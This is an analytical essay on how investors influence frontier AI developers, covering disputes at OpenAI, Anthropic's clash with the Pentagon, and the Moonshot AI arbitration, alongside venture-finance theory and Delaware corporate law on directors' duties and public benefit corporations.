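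Anthropic reached the Pentagon's classified systems through Amazon's cloud, but Amazon also did business with the Pentagon directly, so a strict ban could have forced it to choose between two important customers. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon with its concerns, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

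Other investors' silence is harder to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking out might make the administration angrier, and another said Anthropic had asked its investors to say nothing. Outsiders may therefore have been unable to tell investors who wanted to help from those who wanted Amodei to give way.

There is no sign that Anthropic changed its position. Amodei told investors in early March that the company would keep looking for a solution, but it sued the government and did not abandon either limit. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California ruled in the company's favour in August, calling the government's record "slim", and that the government was expected to appeal. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate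 designation under another law on 25 September, with one judge dissenting.

Investors could have put more pressure on Anthropic by refusing to buy its shares. In April, So (2026) reported in *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* that the company had told the Washington court the designation would probably affect its investors as well as its revenue. A month later, Anthropic raised $65 billion at more than twice its February valuation. Customers may have reassured investors, since Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store within days of the dispute. If sales had fallen, investors might have pushed much harder.

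### The arbitration over Moonshot AI

The third dispute began after Yang Zhilin, a co-founder of Recurrent AI, left to start Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, in March 2023. In November 2024, investors in Recurrent filed for arbitration in Hong Kong against Yang and Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's technology chief.

In arbitration, people chosen by the parties, rather than a court, decide a dispute privately. Five of Recurrent's seven investors, including GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital, brought the claim, according to TechNode (2024). Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* also lists Recurrent as a claimant. Its participation could matter because a claim over technology or staff taken from a company usually belongs to the company, not its shareholders.

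The investors reportedly alleged that the two men had founded Moonshot and raised money for it without first getting the investors' waivers. Founders often promise their investors that they will work only for the company and not start a competitor, and a waiver releases them from that promise. The contracts are not public, so it is unclear what Yang and Zhang had promised, or whether they needed the consent of every investor.

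Zhu Xiaohu, a partner at GSR, made the broader complaint that Moonshot had begun as a project inside Recurrent and spent more than two years there, according to Sun (2024), in *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*. If so, Recurrent's investors had helped pay for the early work and could argue that they deserved part of the new company. The founders' lawyers replied that the claim had no basis in law or fact.

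TechNode (2025) reported that by February 2025 both sides had paid the arbitration centre's fees and the tribunal was in place. In response to the claim, Yang had offered to give up some of his shares, but fewer than the investors wanted. An unresolved claim can make it harder to raise money, so he may have had reason to make an offer even if he expected to win. Neither side appears to have announced how the case ended.

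Despite the arbitration, Moonshot's valuation rose from about $3 billion in late 2024 to $20 billion in May 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), which wrote that the dispute had only "briefly stalled" the company. The value of a 1% stake therefore rose from about $30 million to $200 million. That gave the former investors more reason to hold out for shares and made a small settlement in shares more expensive for Yang.

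American investors would have had more trouble bringing a similar claim in California, where the law voids most promises not to compete. OpenAI's investors, for example, could not easily have stopped the Amodeis and their colleagues from leaving to found Anthropic. They could have sued over stolen trade secrets, but they would have had to prove that the founders had taken something specific.

### Contracts, money and staff

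| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 | Moonshot AI, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' formal rights | Microsoft could veto a merger or restructuring, but not a dismissal | One director and consultation rights, but no known veto over customer contracts | Reported right to withhold consent to the founders' new venture |
| What they did | Pressed the board, offered jobs to staff and studied a lawsuit | Urged a settlement and lobbied officials | Filed for arbitration |
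| Whose interests they defended | The chief executive's and their own | The company's sales and their own | Their own |
| Result | Altman returned within five days | Anthropic kept its limits | Yang offered shares, but no known settlement |

Investors relied on a contract only in the Moonshot case, where they wanted compensation and could wait for it. OpenAI's investors needed a result before the staff left, so Microsoft's ability to hire those employees was far more useful than a legal claim. Microsoft's veto became valuable two years later, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature.

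Investors did not try to make a leader more cautious about AI in any of these cases. At OpenAI, the board tried to restrain the chief executive, and investors helped undo its decision. At Anthropic, some investors wanted Amodei to be more conciliatory towards a customer asking for fewer restrictions. These cases may not be typical, because an investor who privately persuades a chief executive to delay a risky product leaves little public evidence.

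Employees strengthened the chief executive's position in both American disputes. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave with Altman, and the investors got the outcome that they and the staff wanted. In 2026, some of Anthropic's investors told Reuters that Amodei would alienate a core group of employees if he appeared to give in, as well as customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. The investors who wanted a compromise did not get one. Neither case shows what investors could achieve against a chief executive whose employees wanted him to go.

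## Whose interests investors serve

Venture funds and Microsoft both wanted Sam Altman back at OpenAI in 2023. But shareholders in the same company can want opposite things, because they bought at different prices, make money from it in different ways and answer to different people.

### What each kind of investor stands to gain

| Investor | Faster growth | Caution | Early sale or listing | Change of leader |
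|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Very large gains on an early stake | Protects a stake that already dominates the fund | Lets it repay its own investors on time | Better management, but other founders may shun the fund |
| Cloud or chip company | More orders as well as a more valuable stake | Fewer defaults, and perhaps an opening for its own models | Little, especially if a rival buys the company | Useful only if the new leader is a better customer |
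| Sovereign wealth fund | Returns, and sometimes data centres at home | Protects its other investments | Little, since it can wait | Little, and it may lose a personal connection |
| Employees with shares | Personal wealth | Safer jobs, and a mission that some of them value | Cash to spread their risk | Usually a threat to their shares, unless they distrust the leader |

A venture fund pools money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and usually has about ten years to invest it and pay it back. Its managers keep part of the profits, commonly a fifth. One or two companies provide most of a successful fund's gains. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, call these companies "home runs", meaning investments that return at least ten times the sum invested. A company that merely survives adds little to the fund's returns, so the managers want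 each young company to try to become a home run.

That reasoning fits early investors in AI developers better than late ones. A fund that bought into Anthropic at a $965 billion valuation would need the company to be worth almost $10 trillion to make ten times its money. A fund that bought in at a few billion dollars already holds shares worth more than ten times what it paid, and might rather sell some of them than see Anthropic stake everything on one release.

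Suppliers that invest in a developer can earn more from its spending than from their shares in it. For example, delaying a model might reduce a developer's profits by $5 billion and its purchases from one supplier by $10 billion. If that supplier owned 14% of the developer and made a 30% profit on sales, it would lose $0.7 billion as a shareholder and $3 billion as a seller. Minimum payments like Anthropic's would reduce the loss on sales, and the supplier could win customers for its own models during the delay.

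The suppliers also have to satisfy their own shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites Samsung, which lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. A cloud company that urged its partner to slow down could face the same reaction.

Sovereign wealth funds invest for governments, and few have to return money by a fixed date. Some also serve national ambitions. Abu Dhabi's MGX, for instance, invested in OpenAI, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to help develop a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

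In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without some of it.

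Amodei wanted these investors to have a purely financial stake, but he recognised that the hope of more money in later rounds could give them "soft power" that made their requests harder to refuse. He planned to see how much they would invest without conditions and to refuse if they asked for more. Funds from both countries later invested. They have no votes, which limits their power over Anthropic's board, but its executives may still want to please them.

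*Amoral Drift* calls employees and suppliers with equity "superstakeholders". Like other shareholders, they want profit, but they can also cripple a company by withdrawing their labour or computing power. Employees paid only a salary have reason to dislike a risky plan, because they could lose their jobs if it failed and would gain little if it succeeded. Shares give them more to gain. The value of OpenAI employees' holdings had nearly tripled in the year before their early 2024 sale, which gave them a strong reason to want Altman back. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that it can only speculate about how far money explains their revolt. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million shows that some staff cared more about other things than money.

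### Control that recedes as a company succeeds

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), the finance economists Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies. About 80% of the investments used convertible preferred stock. The contracts set out votes, board seats and claims on money separately, and often made them depend on performance.

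If a company did badly, the investors gained control, sometimes full control. For example, a contract might give them two of five board seats, and a third seat if yearly profits fell below $5 million. If the company did better, the founders kept or regained control. If it did very well, the investors kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their other special rights, usually by converting their stock when the company went public.

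This arrangement gives investors power when they are most likely to need it, to replace failing managers or sell the company before the money runs out. It also implies that they have weak control over a thriving company. If a dangerous AI model were a commercial success, contracts tied to financial targets would shift power away from investors as the danger grew. Some of the contracts used other tests, such as a regulator's approval of a drug, so an AI investor could in principle ask for a term that grants it more board seats if a serious safety failure occurs.

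Kaplan and Strömberg studied ordinary start-ups, mostly from the 1990s, not today's AI developers. They recorded the powers that contracts gave investors, but not how often investors used them. Still, Anthropic's history broadly fits their findings. Its investors gained a board seat in 2023, when the company was small, and lost the power to fill it when the company listed at a value of more than $1 trillion.

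### Rewards for founders who take risks

Older research on venture capital mostly treats investors as monitors who keep founders from wasting money, but Broughman and Wansley argue that funds increasingly persuade cautious founders to gamble. A fund can spread its risk over many companies, while a founder has most of their wealth and career in one.

In the model, a start-up needs $20 million in two rounds. The founder chooses between a safe plan and a risky one, and luck then determines how each stage goes. Each of the four outcomes has a 25% chance.

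| First stage, second stage | Company's value under the safe plan | Company's value under the risky plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad, bad | $12 million | $0 |
| Bad, good | $25 million | $50 million |
| Good, bad | $20 million | $0 |
| Good, good | $75 million | $150 million |
| Average | $33 million | $50 million |

The risky plan is worth more on average, so a diversified fund prefers it. The founder values each extra dollar less than the one before, so the model scores a payout to the founder by its square root. If everyone holds common stock, the safe plan scores about 3% higher for the founder than the risky one.

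Preferred stock reverses the founder's choice. In the model, the fund takes back its $20 million first and then shares in whatever is left. The founder now gets nothing in two of the four outcomes under either plan, so the safe plan no longer protects them, and the risky one scores about 60% higher. This makes the founder take more risk but does not compensate them for it, so the fund offers favours, such as a promise not to replace them, a new job if the company fails, or a chance to sell some shares early.

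A fund that monitors closely can raise the company's value by replacing a weak founder after a bad first stage. The founder's average payout is then $31.25 million, compared with $30 million from a fund that promises to leave them in charge. But the two offers are worth almost the same to the founder, at $14.70 million and $14.74 million, once the model includes their dislike of risk and enjoyment of the job. If the second fund also offers to buy $2 million of the founder's shares when the first stage goes well, its offer is worth $17.20 million to them, though the average payout is still $30 million.

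Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that the results depend on the chosen numbers. They support the theory with cases such as Uber and WeWork, and with evidence that founders have gained power. In the 1990s and 2000s, under 10% of venture-backed companies that went public had unequal voting rights, and the share later rose to around 30%. The terms that investors accepted from Mira Murati and from Anthropic's founders also fit this pattern of growing founder power.

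But Broughman and Wansley did not study AI developers either, and their central assumption, that investors have to persuade founders to take risks, may not hold there. Elon Musk, for example, hardly needed persuading. Founders who hold back because of possible harm to the public, rather than fear of personal loss, may also be harder to persuade with early cash.

The greater social problem is that the model includes only money that reaches the founder and the fund. If the risky plan also had a 10% chance of causing $300 million of harm that the company could not pay for, the average cost to other people would be $30 million. The fund would still prefer the plan, even though that cost exceeds the $17 million the plan adds to the company's average value.

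### Whom directors must serve

The leading case on conflicts between investors' nominees and other shareholders is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013). Trados made translation software, and its business was improving when the board agreed in 2005 to sell it for $60 million. Preferred holders were owed $57.9 million before common holders received anything, which would have left $2.1 million for the common holders. But the board had adopted a bonus plan that gave managers the first $7.8 million of the price, so the common holders received nothing.

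The bonuses helped the investors get the votes they needed. A tally in the full opinion, published by Delaware Courts, shows that holders friendly to the sale had 55.4% of all votes, including 11.9% held by the founder, Jochen Hummel. Without him they would have had 43.5%. The board raised his share of the bonus pool from 12% to 14%.

Broughman and Wansley think the investors mainly wanted to spend their time on companies with better prospects. Sequoia's partner on the board told his colleagues that he was giving the investment little attention. The investors were not after a large profit. Hg, the biggest of them, was due $18.9 million on the $16.6 million it had invested.

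A holder of about 5% of the common stock sued. The judge, Travis Laster, held that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its residual claimants, in practice the common holders, who receive what remains after all prior claims. He found that the board had treated them unfairly but that the outcome was fair, because Trados had no realistic chance of growing fast enough to be worth more than the investors' claims. The common stock had therefore been worth nothing before the sale. Pepper Hamilton's *Directors Designated by Venture Capitalists and Other Preferred Stockholders* (2013) nevertheless warned investors' nominees that they could be liable if they failed to pursue value for common holders.

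Investors can also breach their duties by holding out for too much. In 2015 Good Technology, a maker of security software, turned down an offer of $825 million because its board hoped to go public at $1 billion or more. It never did, and six months later the company sold itself for $425 million, of which common stockholders got $40 million. They sued, and Laster found evidence that the directors' own financial interests had made them too willing to gamble. The defendants settled for $52 million before trial.

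The law professors William Bratton and Michael Wachter objected that the Trados rule could encourage directors to gamble. Suppose a company's preferred holders have first claim on $60 million. The company can sell for $50 million today, or carry on with a 20% chance of being worth $120 million and an 80% chance of being worth $20 million. Carrying on is worth $40 million on average, which is less than the sale price, but it gives common holders an average of $12 million, while a sale gives them nothing. Bratton and Wachter wanted directors to maximise the combined value of all the shares. Leo Strine, a former head of the Court of Chancery, replied that no court had ever required directors to pursue a plan without a genuine chance of success.

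This conflict mostly has little effect while an AI developer is thriving. Even if all the money Anthropic raised privately had carried a standard liquidation preference, the company's value would have had to fall by about 85% from its May 2026 level before a sale left common holders with nothing. The latest investors, however, would have had reason to disagree with the others after a much smaller fall.

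The Trados rule concerns how directors treat one group of shareholders compared with another, so it is also of little help in deciding how much profit the directors of a public benefit corporation may give up for safety.

### Lawsuits over a neglected purpose

The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires shareholders to own a minimum stake before bringing any type of claim that a public benefit corporation's directors failed to balance the required interests. Anthropic's listing lowered that minimum to $2 million of shares, which a few worried employees or a campaign group could assemble. They would still have to meet the other conditions for suing. For a claim on the company's behalf, these include having owned shares when the directors acted.

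Large investors have little reason to bring such a case. An investor with a 2% stake would benefit from only 2% of any money it won for the company, and its shares might fall if it won an order to delay a profitable product. Damages are also unlikely because, unless the charter says otherwise, failing to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when deciding whether directors are personally liable. *Amoral Drift* reports that hardly anyone has sued directors over a company's public purpose.

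Shareholders may also find it hard to tell whether a company is neglecting its purpose. Under the Delaware Code, a public benefit corporation must give them a statement about its public benefit at least every two years. It can report more often, publish the statement or have an outsider certify its record, but the law does not require it to.

Morley and colleagues gave large shareholders the power to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement, and that power has a similar bias. *Amoral Drift* predicts that shareholders will sue trustees who damage the company, but not trustees who let it profit from something unsafe.

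### Investors as a check on founders

Despite these incentives, large investors may be the only outsiders with both the information and the power to restrain a founder. Customers, for example, don't see board papers. In June 2017 five Uber investors, led by the venture firm Benchmark, demanded that Travis Kalanick, the company's co-founder and chief executive, resign after a series of scandals. He agreed within a day. The investors were protecting the value of their shares, but their interests coincided with those of people the company had treated badly.

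Benchmark sued Kalanick for fraud that August, and other founders and investors turned on it. One venture capitalist said he would not take money from Benchmark partner Bill Gurley even to open a McDonald's. Investors seldom confront founders because doing so could keep them out of other promising start-ups.

Investors with stakes in several developers may have a financial reason to want them to race less. If one developer gains $4 billion by releasing a model before it has finished testing, and its rival loses $5 billion as a result, an investor with 1% of the first company only gains $40 million, while an investor with 1% of each loses $10 million. Microsoft, Nvidia and Sequoia all own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

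Some evidence from other industries suggests that shared owners weaken competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that overlapping shareholders raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, though other economists dispute the finding. The effect is probably weaker in AI. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, so it gains from a race between them even if they lose out. Few shared owners have enough votes to slow a developer down, and arranging a joint delay between competitors could break competition law.

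Very large, diversified funds have a broader interest in safety. A sovereign fund with $1 trillion might have $10 billion of it in one developer. A hasty release might raise the value of that stake by $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that would cut the value of the fund's other holdings by a quarter. The expected loss of about $2.5 billion exceeds the gain, so the fund should oppose the release on financial grounds alone. A venture fund invested only in technology companies would have much less to lose elsewhere, even if the pension funds that invest in it had a lot to lose.

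Some investors also care about more than money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term "amoral drift", argue that shareholders act on their ethical views only when they feel responsible for the result. It is harder for a private company's largest investors to dismiss their votes as unimportant than for people who own a few shares in a listed company. But professional managers invest for clients who usually hired them to make a profit.

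Fried and Reiter give a different reason to leave investors some power. They object to directors and trustees who can override investors but answer to nobody. In their main example, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Its owner, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter count Altman's dismissal as a second example, since several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

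In their view, the ability of a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders to remove its trustees reduces this danger but also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. Two cases are slim evidence, and one concerns an ice cream company rather than an AI developer. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

### When other people bear the cost

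The main argument against relying on investors is that they have good reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company, but little financial reason to care how much worse a catastrophe would be for everyone else. An investor with $1 billion in a developer loses $1 billion whether a model causes $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Broughman and Wansley add that some harms appear only after investors have sold their shares.

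Investors might even use their influence to remove safeguards. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that venture funds can use the prospect of further funding to push a start-up to make safety a lower priority, and that technology companies with influence over it can do the same. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. Public investors could prompt such a request just by offering less for the shares.

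*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong shareholders. They limited ordinary shareholders' votes but paid scarce engineers and cloud suppliers in shares, which gave a profit motive to the groups they depended on most. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use suggests that this drift toward profit is not inevitable, at least while a company can raise money easily.

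The chapter considers two ways to change the incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety impartially, and shares that staff earn over three years would not deter them from creating a danger that took ten years to appear. The company could also borrow on terms that penalised it for abandoning its mission, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. One proposed bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals, and another would turn into shares if it gave them up, diluting the shareholders who had pushed for the change. Few investors would want to buy such debt on the scale that AI developers need.

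Tallarita (2023) argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that even inventive structures will struggle to contain the profit motive because AI companies need huge investments. Board Agenda quotes him as concluding that such structures can help for a time but cannot replace "the public governance of catastrophic risks". Fried and Reiter worry more about overzealous directors than about greedy investors, but they give another reason to agree. If one developer turns down profitable but dangerous work, its less cautious competitors will take it. Fried and Reiter still see some value in guardians inside the companies because they accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology.
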